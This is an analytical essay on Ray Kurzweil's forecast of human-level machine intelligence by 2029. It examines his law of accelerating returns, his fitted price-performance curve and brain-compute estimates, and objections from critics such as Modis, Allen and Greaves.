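# Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machine intelligence: computing trends against unsolved sub-problems

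## Two ways to forecast human-level machine intelligence

Human-level machine intelligence, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the literature, means a machine that can do any cognitive task an educated human can. People have been predicting when it will arrive since the early days of computing. The British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed a test for machine thinking in 1950, expected success by 2000. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, has said since 1999 that it will arrive in 2029, based chiefly on how fast computing has grown. His critics instead ask which parts of intelligence nobody yet knows how to build, and how long each will take.

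Kurzweil forecasts by trend extrapolation, which assumes that a measured past rate of change will continue. A driver who has covered 300 kilometres in three hours and expects to cover the last 100 in one more is extrapolating a trend. The critics use bottom-up assessment, listing the problems that remain to be solved and judging how hard each one is. The driver would be working bottom-up if they found a ferry and a mountain pass ahead on the map and added up the time for each.

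Either driver can be badly wrong. The one who goes by average speed doesn't know about the ferry, and the one who goes by the map may have an old map or be bad at guessing how long ferries take. These worries are serious for machine intelligence. We can forecast machine intelligence from growth in computing only if more computing brings more intelligence, or at least makes it easier to produce. The critics need a roughly complete list of missing parts and an estimate of how long it will take to do work that nobody has ever done.

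Researchers have made such lists since the field began. Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) quotes the mathematician John McCarthy's plan for a 1956 study at Dartmouth College to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. Each is a sub-problem, meaning one ability or piece of knowledge that people think human-level intelligence requires. McCarthy's list still seems sensible, but he planned only two months of work by ten people.

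### Growth, compute and software

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. A quantity that starts at N₀ and has a doubling time T reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after a time t.

Kurzweil says that price-performance, the calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, doubles about every sixteen months. Roughly eighteen years passed between his 2005 book and the writing of his 2024 one. In that time, price-performance would double thirteen and a half times, growing about 11,600-fold. He reports an 11,200-fold gain after inflation. If it had instead grown by its starting amount every sixteen months, the increase would have been fourteen- or fifteenfold.

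Forecasters usually use the formula in reverse, to get a date from an amount of computing. With a doubling time of T, growth by a factor R takes T × log₂R. If a forecaster underestimates the computing that a thinking machine needs by a factor of ten, the error delays the date by log₂10, or about 3.3, doublings. At a doubling time of sixteen months, that is less than four and a half years. Much of the appeal of trend extrapolation is that a forecaster can be vague about the requirement and still fairly precise about the year, provided that the doubling time holds and computing is the limiting factor.

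The distinction between hardware and software matters so much to the dispute because compute is not always the scarce resource. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, counted in operations. Hardware supplies it. Software consists of the instructions the hardware runs and, in systems that learn, whatever those systems have learned.

Kurzweil describes two old programs that faced different obstacles. For the General Problem Solver of 1959, the obstacle was hardware, and faster computers have since removed it. The program looked for proofs by combining axioms. With ten axioms to choose from at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible combinations. A good computer of that year did about 100,000 operations a second, so even at one operation per combination it would have needed some 32 million years to try them all. On Kurzweil's figures, a machine that Google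 rented out in 2023 would need about four seconds.

MYCIN, a 1970s program, diagnosed infections using if-then rules, and in a 1979 evaluation it did at least as well as the physicians. But correcting one mistake in the rules tended to cause others. A set of n rules has 2^n − 1 combinations in which something can go wrong, which is over a million for twenty rules. A faster computer would have run the same rules faster without correcting their mistakes.

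Kurzweil recognises that hardware alone is not enough. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) has one chapter on reaching the brain's computational capacity and another on what he calls the software of human intelligence, the organisation and content that hardware needs in order to think. He and his critics disagree about how closely the software will follow the hardware. Publicity for his 1999 book, on a Social Science Research Council page, predicts computers that exceed the brain in memory and computational ability, "with human-level capabilities not far behind". Critics can accept that computers will surpass the brain on both measures and eventually reach human-level capabilities, but still doubt that the second step will come soon after the first.

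### Kurzweil's forecast from 1990 to 2026

Kurzweil came to forecasting as an engineer. HumanX's speaker page, *Ray Kurzweil*, credits him with inventing the first optical character recognition that worked in any typeface and the first machine to read print aloud to blind people. He studied at MIT from 1965 under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In 2024 his publisher described him as a principal researcher at Google.

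In 1990 Kurzweil was much less definite about dates than he later became. *Passing the Turing Test*, a section of his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, discusses Turing's proposal, in which human judges question a machine and a person by text and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil expected machines to pass in stages rather than on a single day. Programs would first match people in narrow fields, and people would rely on such programs widely by about 2000. Reports of a full pass would begin in the following decade, but experts would argue over the method for decades more. He placed the last stage, when no reasonable person familiar with the field would dispute the result, "sometime between 2020 and 2070".

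In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil narrowed the fifty-year window to a single year, predicting that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. (According to publicity for a 2024 talk, MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), experts at the time expected human-level machines to take a century.) He repeated the date in 2005 and again in 2024. In June 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic, took an interview to mean that Kurzweil had moved the date to a later year. Kurzweil emailed to correct him, and Marcus (2024) published the reply. Kurzweil wrote that he had neither revised nor redefined the prediction, and that AGI was still "AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can". He added that writing as well as the best human poets was a higher bar and might take longer. Marcus stood by his own forecast of no AGI by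 2029.

In April 2026, at the HumanX conference in San Francisco, Kurzweil said that AGI would happen "certainly by the latest, by 2029", according to Future Nexus. He also granted there that the definition of AGI may be vague, according to *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun.

The concession matters because his target seems to have risen while the date stayed the same. In 1999 he required the machine to converse by text like a human. In the 2024 email he required it to do any cognitive task an educated human can. In a podcast interview, if the summary in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown* is accurate, he said that a machine that passes the Turing test only matches an ordinary person, and that AGI requires expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights across them.

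Kurzweil argues that the difference should not matter much. In the 2024 book he reasons that a machine able to pass the test would already outdo the best humans in most fields, and would have to hide this, since solving any mathematical problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. He may be right, but a machine could also converse flawlessly and still fail at some of the work that educated people do. If such a machine were the best available at the end of 2029, Kurzweil's 1999 forecast would be right and his 2026 forecast wrong.

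### How the definition moves the date

The date AI researchers expect for human-level machine intelligence shifts by 69 years depending on how it is defined. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and gave different groups different definitions. One group gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. The other group gave dates for "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. Both groups were to consider only what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

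Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, use this 69-year gap to show how much a forecast depends on its target. The gap does show this, but it is also odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do nearly every occupation. Grace and colleagues call the two targets "quite similar" and suspect that the wording of the questions explains at least part of the difference. The respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks, or they may have predicted adoption after all.

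Grace and colleagues also raise the possibility that thinking about specific cases led people to give later dates for full automation. Before dating full automation, these respondents had dated four particular occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. If those questions did push their dates back, the survey bears directly on the dispute over method, as a small accidental experiment in which people who worked through specific cases gave later dates than people who judged the whole at once. We can't tell from the survey which group was closer to the truth.

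The form of the question changed the forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. Researchers who were given a probability and asked for a year put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence seventeen years away, while those who were given a year and asked for a probability put it thirty-four years away. In the year before these answers were collected in autumn 2023, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence had moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, so that date is a poor guide to what the same researchers would say now.

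Forecast dates depend on how human-level intelligence is defined. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026 the median forecast on the site Metaculus was about 2033, for criteria less demanding than many definitions of AGI. They also describe a definition close to Kurzweil's, which compares a machine with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory. On that scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. Such scores are more informative than a verdict of "not yet AGI" because they show where a machine falls short.

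Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it affects society. The gains from electricity took two to four decades after its first adoption to appear across American manufacturing. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Kurzweil's 2029 claim is about existence, so unemployment figures for 2030 will not refute it.

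### Judging a forecast on its own terms

Assessing a forecast on its own terms means asking whether its stated premises came true and whether its conclusion follows from them. Whether another method would have done better is a separate question that should wait. Kurzweil's argument has a premise about hardware, a premise about software, and the conclusion that a human-level machine will exist by 2029. In its summary *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts separates these premises from his claims about the Singularity, the larger transformation he expects around 2045, but notes that both appear to have the same justification.

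The argument can therefore fail in several ways. Computing might not have grown as Kurzweil predicted, or it might have grown on schedule without anyone finding the software. Even if both premises hold, machines might still fall short of human level because they lack something else, such as experience of the physical world. Saying only that extrapolation is a bad method does not address any of these possibilities. But a critic who names an ability that machines lack, and gives reasons to think it will take decades, challenges the software premise. Kurzweil has to answer that objection because his own argument depends on the premise.

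A forecast can also give the right date for the wrong reasons. Suppose the driver who went by average speed forecast an arrival at six, lost an hour to a breakdown, gained an hour because a new bridge had replaced the ferry, and arrived at six. That success is no reason to trust the driver's next forecast. The same could happen to Kurzweil, whose 2005 chapter on software is subtitled "How to Reverse Engineer the Human Brain". If engineers produce a human-level machine in 2029 by training it on vast quantities of text, with little help from brain science, he will have the year right and an important part of the explanation wrong. If instead his premises hold and the machine arrives in 2032, the miss should count less against his method than a lucky hit would count in its favour.

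None of this works unless the scoring rule is settled beforehand, and with Kurzweil it often hasn't been. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* calls the scoring of his predictions "a difficult and contentious exercise". Kurzweil himself scored Turing's prediction generously. Turing had allowed fifty years, and Kurzweil calculated in 1990 that success between 2020 and 2070 would mean Turing was off by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4, which he thought "not bad" for so long a prediction. Kurzweil's 1999 forecast allowed thirty years. By the same standard, a machine that arrived between 2041 and 2071 would be excusable, and that range includes the surveyed researchers' forecast of 2047.

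## Kurzweil's argument from the growth of computing

Kurzweil first plotted technology trends to time his own inventions. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says most inventors fail because they bring a working device to a market that isn't ready for it. So he built mathematical models of how quickly computers, communications and brain scanning were improving. He uses the same method to forecast human-level machine intelligence, a project several decades long.

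Kurzweil gave the argument most fully in a 2001 essay and in an appendix to his 2005 book. In both, he uses equations and a fitted curve to predict how much computing $1,000 will buy. In the essay, he also argues, mostly by example, that the software of intelligence will follow.

### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as an evolutionary process in which the products of one stage help create the next. Engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous generation of chips, so better computers help them develop the next ones sooner. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the process further. Kurzweil calls the resulting exponential growth the law of accelerating returns.

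Kurzweil accepts that no single method of computing, which he calls a paradigm, can improve forever. Each follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, becomes rapid and levels off as the method nears its limits. He claims that inventors find a new paradigm when the current one is nearly exhausted, so that successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth.

His evidence is a plot of the inflation-adjusted speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar kept rising through all four changes of technology. Kurzweil reports that its doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he was writing.

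Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm. In the mid-1970s Gordon Moore of Intel noted that chip makers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months. Kurzweil adds that the smaller circuits also run twice as fast, for a fourfold gain every two years. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits as the next paradigm.

The limit on shrinking transistors therefore doesn't refute Kurzweil's argument. A critic would have to show that no successor technology will be ready in time, though Kurzweil can't show that one will be. Computing has already moved to a new technology four times, which is some evidence that it will do so again, but in 2001 the candidates, such as carbon nanotubes, optical computing and DNA computing, were still research projects. Chipmakers could also run short of money before they reach physical limits. *Singularity as phase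 transition* (2011) cites an estimate that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years.

### From feedback to an equation

The 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), puts the feedback into two equations. V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, t is time, and c₁ and c₂ are constants:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

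Kurzweil assumes that computing power V is proportional to knowledge W (V = c₁W), and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power (dW/dt = c₂V). Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. A quantity that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. V also grows exponentially, with a doubling time of ln 2/(c₁c₂).

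This gives a constant doubling time, but the 49 machines show a shrinking one. Kurzweil therefore adds spending on computation, N, which he takes to grow exponentially as well: N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both spending and computing power:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially instead of staying constant. The solution is the double exponential W = A·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)], where A is a constant.

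The algebra is sound, so the argument depends on its two premises, which Kurzweil calls observations but which are assumptions. The first is that each addition to knowledge adds the same amount of computing power. He considers this conservative because separate innovations usually multiply one another's effects. The second is that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. This assumes that human engineers never become the bottleneck and that good ideas get no harder to find as the easy ones run out.

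A century of exponential growth doesn't confirm these assumptions either, because other mechanisms would produce the same curve. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec supposes that people add to knowledge (W) at a steady pace without help from computers, so that dW/dt = 1, and that each addition multiplies computing power (V), so that V = e^W. Computing power then grows as V = e^t, which is Moore's law without feedback. If computers take over the work of adding to knowledge, so that dW/dt = V, computing power in the model becomes infinite at a finite date.

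Kurzweil knows how sensitive the outcome is to the choice of equation. In the appendix he shows that dW/dt = W² also reaches infinity in finite time, and Moravec notes in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that any power of W even slightly above 1 does the same. Kurzweil rejects such equations because matter and energy seem finite, and because the record looks to him like a double exponential. But *Singularity as phase transition* reports that a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a definite date, fitted the data better than his double exponential more often than not. Since nobody expects literal infinity, a good fit to the past evidently doesn't identify the right curve for the future.

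### The fitted curve

For actual dates Kurzweil uses a formula fitted to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For the year 2000, the inner exponent is 1 and 20.40/6.00 is 3.4. The outer exponent is therefore 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 should buy 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion, calculations per second. For 2010, the inner exponent is 1.1 and 3.4^1.1 is about 3.84, which gives 10^12.1, a little over a trillion. For 2023, 3.4^1.23 is about 4.51, which gives 10^16.0. The doubling times below follow from the slope of the same curve.

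| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5.0 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 10^0.1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 14 months |
| 2010 | 10^12.1 | 13 months |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 | 11 months |
| 2029 | 10^18.1 | 10 months |

The formula implies a roughly four-million-fold gain between 2000 and 2023. It also implies that the doubling time keeps shrinking, and that after 2000 it is always shorter than the sixteen months Kurzweil gave in his 2024 book.

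The acceleration has drawn much criticism. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who reviewed the book, points out in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that Kurzweil finds double exponentials only when he divides performance by price. Modis argues that performance and price each follow an S-curve, and that the ratio of two S-curves need not be a double exponential. It can even grow more slowly than a simple exponential.

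He may well be right, but the 2029 forecast barely depends on the acceleration. If price-performance had kept growing at the formula's rate for 2000, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2026 instead of 2023. Acceleration matters much more for the distant dates. Kurzweil predicts that $1,000 will buy the capacity of ten billion human brains around 2049, but at the constant rate this would not happen until about 2066.

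A worse problem is that the equations and the curve are not really consistent with each other. In the model, the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to spending. In the fitted formula, that rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, so spending on computation should have risen only 3.4-fold too. Kurzweil puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which implies some $300 billion a year in 1905, when there was hardly any computing to buy. Actual spending must have grown far faster, and each extra dollar must have bought less progress than the equations imply. The curve may still be a good summary of the 49 machines, but the theory gives it little support.

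### How much computing a brain does

To turn a curve for computers into a forecast about intelligence, Kurzweil needs an estimate of how much computing a brain does. In 2001 he multiplied three rough figures:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

His formula reaches that level for $1,000 late in 2023. In the 2005 appendix he uses 10¹⁶ for a functional simulation, one that reproduces what each region of the brain does. He also gives 10¹⁹ for a simulation that includes the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection, assuming that each connection handles a hundred events a second and each event takes a thousand calculations. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the management writer Tom Peters's website, he gives a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶. These are all estimates that depend on what one counts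 as a calculation and how much biological detail one thinks can be left out, and other researchers' later estimates span an even wider range.

Kurzweil writes that raising or lowering the estimate of the brain's computing capacity "by orders of magnitude" shifts the prediction by relatively few years. On his formula, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second around the start of 2023 and 10¹⁹ in 2031, so underestimating the brain a thousandfold would delay the predicted date by a little under nine years. With a steady doubling time of sixteen months, the same mistake would delay it by more than thirteen years. Even on his formula, Kurzweil's full range of estimates, from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹, covers about fifteen years, which is half the length of a forecast made in 1999 for 2029.

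He has also been inconsistent about the hardware date. His 1999 book gave 2019 for a $1,000 machine with the capacity of a brain. His 2001 essay says personal computers will reach that capacity "by around 2020", but gives 2023 a few paragraphs earlier. A review of the 2005 book on Fourmilab reports the date as 2020, while the book's appendix gives 2023. Even a few years make a large difference in capacity. By the formula, $1,000 in 2020 buys about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, roughly an eighteenth of the 2001 brain estimate. The formula is the fairest version to test because it leaves the least room for argument afterwards.

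Comparisons between Kurzweil's projection and real chips have to account for the type of calculation. Kurzweil notes in the essay that his data from 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations of a neural network, a program made of many connected units loosely modelled on neurons. He expected these to cost at most a hundredth as much as an ordinary processor's calculations, a difference he equated to about six years of progress. Without that assumption, the date when $1,000 buys the computing capacity of a human brain would move from 2023 to about 2029.

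The $1,000 figure is only a convenient benchmark. A laboratory with $10 million can buy ten thousand times as much computing, and by the formula it could have had 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2011. Kurzweil likewise predicted that supercomputers would match the brain by 2010. By 2029, the formula gives $1,000 the capacity of some sixty brains. Cheap hardware would let more people experiment, but on Kurzweil's own figures well-funded researchers would by then have had enough of it for almost twenty years, so the 2029 date is a forecast about software.

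### The case for software by 2029

Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) summarised Kurzweil's thesis as the belief that insufficient computing power is the only obstacle to genuine artificial intelligence. But Kurzweil agrees with the objection that computing capacity does not imply ability. In the interview on Peters's site, he said that without the software, "we'll just have very fast calculators".

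Kurzweil names two ways of getting the software. The one he found most compelling in 2001 was to reverse-engineer the brain, which means working out how it functions and building machines on the same principles. Researchers would scan brains in ever finer detail, starting with thin slices of frozen brains and with scanners outside the skull. He expected that by about 2030 they could send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries to record every connection from close up. They would use the scans to build a model of each region, then run improved versions of the models on electronic hardware.

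Kurzweil treats reverse engineering the brain separately from whole brain emulation, which he considers more controversial. An emulation copies one person's entire brain, including memories, and can in principle work without anyone understanding how that person thinks. Reverse engineering requires understanding how thinking works but can leave out most of the brain's detail.

Kurzweil argues that most of the brain's detail is repetition. Describing every connection in a brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes. The human genome holds only about a billion bytes, and he estimates that about a hundred million would remain after removing redundancy, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. Since the genome contains the brain's initial design, he concludes that the design must be fairly simple. He estimates that interaction with the world then increases the brain's complexity more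 than ten-million-fold.

A reader commenting on *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, a LessWrong post, objected that the genome is short only because cells and chemistry interpret it. One could likewise encode all of Wikipedia in a single bit by agreeing beforehand that the bit stands for it. Another reader replied that the point about information still holds in principle, once one adds a fixed amount for the interpreter. The first reader's objection seems stronger when it comes to forecasting dates, because the interpreter could be enormous and a short program can still be very hard to find. Kurzweil's argument still supports the narrower claim that nobody has to design a hundred trillion connections one by one. His numbers also imply that a machine with the brain's initial design would still have nearly everything to learn.

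Kurzweil cites as evidence of progress Lloyd Watts's computer model of part of the human hearing system, which follows five parallel pathways and locates and identifies sounds in real time. He says such simulations need about a thousandth of the computing that the neurons they replace could theoretically perform. He also describes an experiment in San Diego in which artificial neurons connected to a network of spiny lobster neurons behaved like the real ones. In the Computerwoche interview *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything*, he says that the amount of data about the brain doubles every year, and that researchers can turn data on a region into a detailed mathematical model fairly quickly.

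The argument depends on this last step, the claim that understanding keeps up with data. Kurzweil bases his computing curve on 49 machines, but he supports this claim with only some promising examples, and a model of hearing falls far short of a model of reasoning. In the appendix he says that similar formulas apply to "our knowledge of human intelligence", but he fits no curve to it. When O'Keefe (2013) asked him in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* when a functioning artificial brain would be possible, he repeated 2029 and said that both hardware and software were "progressing exponentially". Price-performance has an obvious unit, but it is hard to think of one for progress in understanding the brain.

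The schedule is also tight. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2029 it would be possible to scan a person's brain in every relevant detail and re-create its processes in a computer. He expected the blood-cell robots around 2030. If researchers needed complete scans before working out the principles, they would have no time left to do so. He can reply that they will understand most regions earlier from poorer scans, as Watts did with hearing. That is possible, but then his scanning forecasts do little to support the date.

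Kurzweil describes the other way to get the software in one paragraph of the 2001 essay. Researchers would train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language. He expected computers to read and understand text on their own by the second decade of the century. They could then read "all of the world's literature", gather knowledge from the web and the physical world, and share it with one another. This approach is powerful because what one computer learns can be copied to others. His researchers had spent years using thousands of hours of recordings to teach one computer to recognise speech, and any other computer could then load the results in seconds.

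Companies have since built language models in much this way, so the paragraph looks more accurate now than the many pages on scanning. It also gives a better reason for software to follow hardware, because cheaper computing lets researchers train bigger networks on more text but helps neuroscientists only indirectly. But Kurzweil didn't estimate how much training would produce human-level ability, so neither this route nor scanning yields the 2029 date. He set the six-year gap between brain-scale hardware for $1,000 and human-level intelligence by judgement rather than calculation.

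### Whether Kurzweil chose his evidence

Early in his 2005 book, Kurzweil shows milestones from the Big Bang to the internet arriving ever closer together, and he uses them to argue that acceleration is universal. The data came from Modis, who thinks poorly of them. Of the fourteen lists of milestones Modis had collected, only Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar covered the whole period with dates. Modis had added the dates to another list himself, and a third consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil counted an average of thirteen of these lists as a fifteenth, and claimed fifteen independent sources.

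Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, also calculated that if the pattern continued exponentially, the next milestones would come in 2009 and 2015, and by 2022 there would be a new one every six days. He could find no obvious candidate for 2009. He suspects that there may never have been an acceleration. People know more about recent events than distant ones, so any generation that lists the most important events in history will find them clustered near its own time.

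That damages Kurzweil's universal law much more than his forecast for 2029, which only needs computing to accelerate, or even just to keep growing. The 49 machines are separate evidence. Anyone can look up what a computer cost and how fast it ran, but not how important the Renaissance was.

The LessWrong review complains more broadly that Kurzweil cherry-picked his curves and ignored technologies that did not follow the law. When readers asked for examples, others listed processor clock speeds, nuclear power, drug discovery, construction costs and transport. One pointed out that the speed record for crewed aircraft dated from 1976. Kurzweil's defenders answered that cars had become much safer, if not faster, and that the right measure was computation per dollar, not clock speed.

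The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of technology. Readers of the same review complained that for solar power Kurzweil used total installed capacity, which was doubling every two years. The energy that a dollar bought had been doubling only about once a decade. Installed capacity can rise simply because people spend more, so it says less about how good the technology has become. Other measures even point the opposite way. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* mentions the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who holds that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on how one measures it. (The article's author found him as unconvincing as Kurzweil.)

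Kurzweil claims in the essay that the law applies to all of technology, but that it can be measured with "remarkable precision" in information technologies. The first claim looks false, or at best untestable. The second allows a narrower defence, that slow aircraft have nothing to do with the price of computing. This defence works for hardware, but much less well for reverse-engineering the brain. Scanners may improve as quickly as chips do, but Kurzweil also needs the work of interpreting the scans to progress like the technologies on his graphs. That work is laboratory science, and has at least as much in common with drug discovery as with computing. The objection applies less to training networks on text, which relies mainly on computing and on writing that already exists.

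Modis also argues against the handover between paradigms. A series of S-curves, he says, usually sits inside a larger S-curve that levels off too. Italy's railways, for example, spread in three waves and then stopped expanding. Kurzweil accepts that growth has limits but doesn't expect computing to approach them this century. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits Kurzweil with knowing that every exponential eventually flattens, but disagrees with him about how long the present ones will last.

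So the dispute is about where the ceiling is, and early data are almost useless for finding it. The standard S-curve is X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Long before the midpoint, it is nearly identical to an exponential. Modis calculates that the two differ by only 15% even when growth has reached 13% of the ceiling. In his own work on world population, he got a ceiling of 9 billion people from twentieth-century data, but 1,750 billion, with an uncertainty of up to 75%, when he fitted the same kind of curve to data since the time of Christ.

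In 2006 Modis drew a rule of thumb for locating the ceiling from the histories of population, American oil production and Moore's law: once growth begins to look explosive, less than a hundredfold increase remains. Kurzweil thought in 2005 that technology had about reached this point. By Kurzweil's later count, price-performance has since risen 11,200-fold. That count may be too high, but it would have to be more than a hundred times too high for the rule to hold. Extrapolating an S-curve is as speculative as extrapolating an exponential, because one has to guess the ceiling.

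### Claims with dates

Kurzweil's theory is hard to test directly, but he predicted dates for enough of its consequences to allow a check. The price-performance figures come from the formula, and the rest come from the 2001 essay unless the table gives another source.

| Claim | Due | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 buys about 10^12.1 calculations per second | 2010 | The best available machines falling well short of a trillion |
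| A supercomputer reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2010 | No such machine until years later |
| Computers read and understand text on their own | 2010s | Programs that still needed people to interpret text for them in 2020 |
| Moore's law ends and a new paradigm keeps up the pace | By 2019 | Slower gains in price-performance as the shrinking of transistors ends |
| $1,000 buys about 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2023 (he also gave 2019 and 2020 for brain capacity) | A shortfall too large for his neural-network discount to explain |
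| The doubling time of price-performance keeps shrinking | 11 months by 2023 | A steady or lengthening doubling time |
| Researchers can make complete, detailed maps of the human brain | 2020s | Complete maps only of smaller brains, or of fragments of a human one |
| A machine reaches human-level intelligence | 2029 (1999 book, repeated to O'Keefe) | Cognitive tasks that educated people can do and no machine can at the end of 2029 |
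| Robots the size of blood cells can scan a brain from inside | About 2030 | No working device of that kind |

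## The argument from unsolved sub-problems

On Kurzweil's own figures, well-funded laboratories would have brain-scale hardware almost twenty years before 2029, so his date depends on how long the software takes. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that the software would take far longer than Kurzweil allowed. They were answering his forecast of a Singularity around 2045, but most of their argument concerns an earlier step, building a machine that thinks as well as a person. Any reason to doubt that this will happen by 2045 is a stronger reason to doubt that it will happen by 2029.

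### Three routes to the software

A human-level machine needs programs that nobody has written. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out three ways of getting them. Researchers could reverse-engineer the brain, copy a brain in enough detail that the copy works, or build something equivalent from scratch. If these are the only ways and all three are slow, human-level machine intelligence is far off.

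Allen and Greaves say that progress in understanding the brain is irregular, with long stretches of laboratory work and occasional, unpredictable insights. They compare neuroscience to nuclear fusion and cancer research. Their examples, as listed by AI Impacts, include long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons after repeated activity, and neuroplasticity, the brain's capacity to rewire itself. Discoveries like these made neuroscientists rethink existing beliefs, and that kind of change is hard to represent as a point on a rising curve.

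Whole brain emulation seems to avoid the need for this understanding. Allen and Greaves reply, with an analogy that appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together. Cannon (2011) objects in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand.

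Cannon is right that the modeller needs no theory of thought, but the modeller does need to know how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs and changes with use, and a scan of a neuron's shape doesn't reveal that. So copying a brain replaces a very large scientific problem with a smaller one, and the dispute is about how much smaller it is.

The case against building machine intelligence from scratch is the weakest. Allen and Greaves claim that nobody can create the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Yet brains evolved without anyone understanding cognition, and companies now train language models whose inner workings they can't fully explain. These models may well fall short of human level, but they show that engineers can build capable software without first having a theory of the capability. Allen's example of brittle AI was a program that could not infer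 that a tightrope walker must have good balance. A commenter in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a 2011 online discussion, thought that a machine able to do so would probably be close to full intelligence. Language models now draw such inferences easily, and people still argue about what else is missing.

### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves also give a reason to expect progress in understanding the mind to slow, which they call the complexity brake. As researchers study a natural system more deeply, they need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories. In the passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves say that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

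Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that each advance makes the next one easier. Both effects can operate at once, because scanners and computers can improve while the remaining questions get harder. A toy model shows how much depends on the balance. Let U be the amount of understanding, let research effort grow as e^(gt), and let each further unit of understanding cost e^(kU), where g and k are constants. Then:

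dU/dt = e^(gt)/e^(kU)

In the long run, U grows by g/k a year. Progress is only steady, even though effort grows exponentially, because the effort needed for each further advance also grows exponentially. If that requirement instead rose in proportion to U, understanding would still grow exponentially, with a doubling time twice that of effort. This would delay Kurzweil's schedule, whereas merely steady progress would invalidate it.

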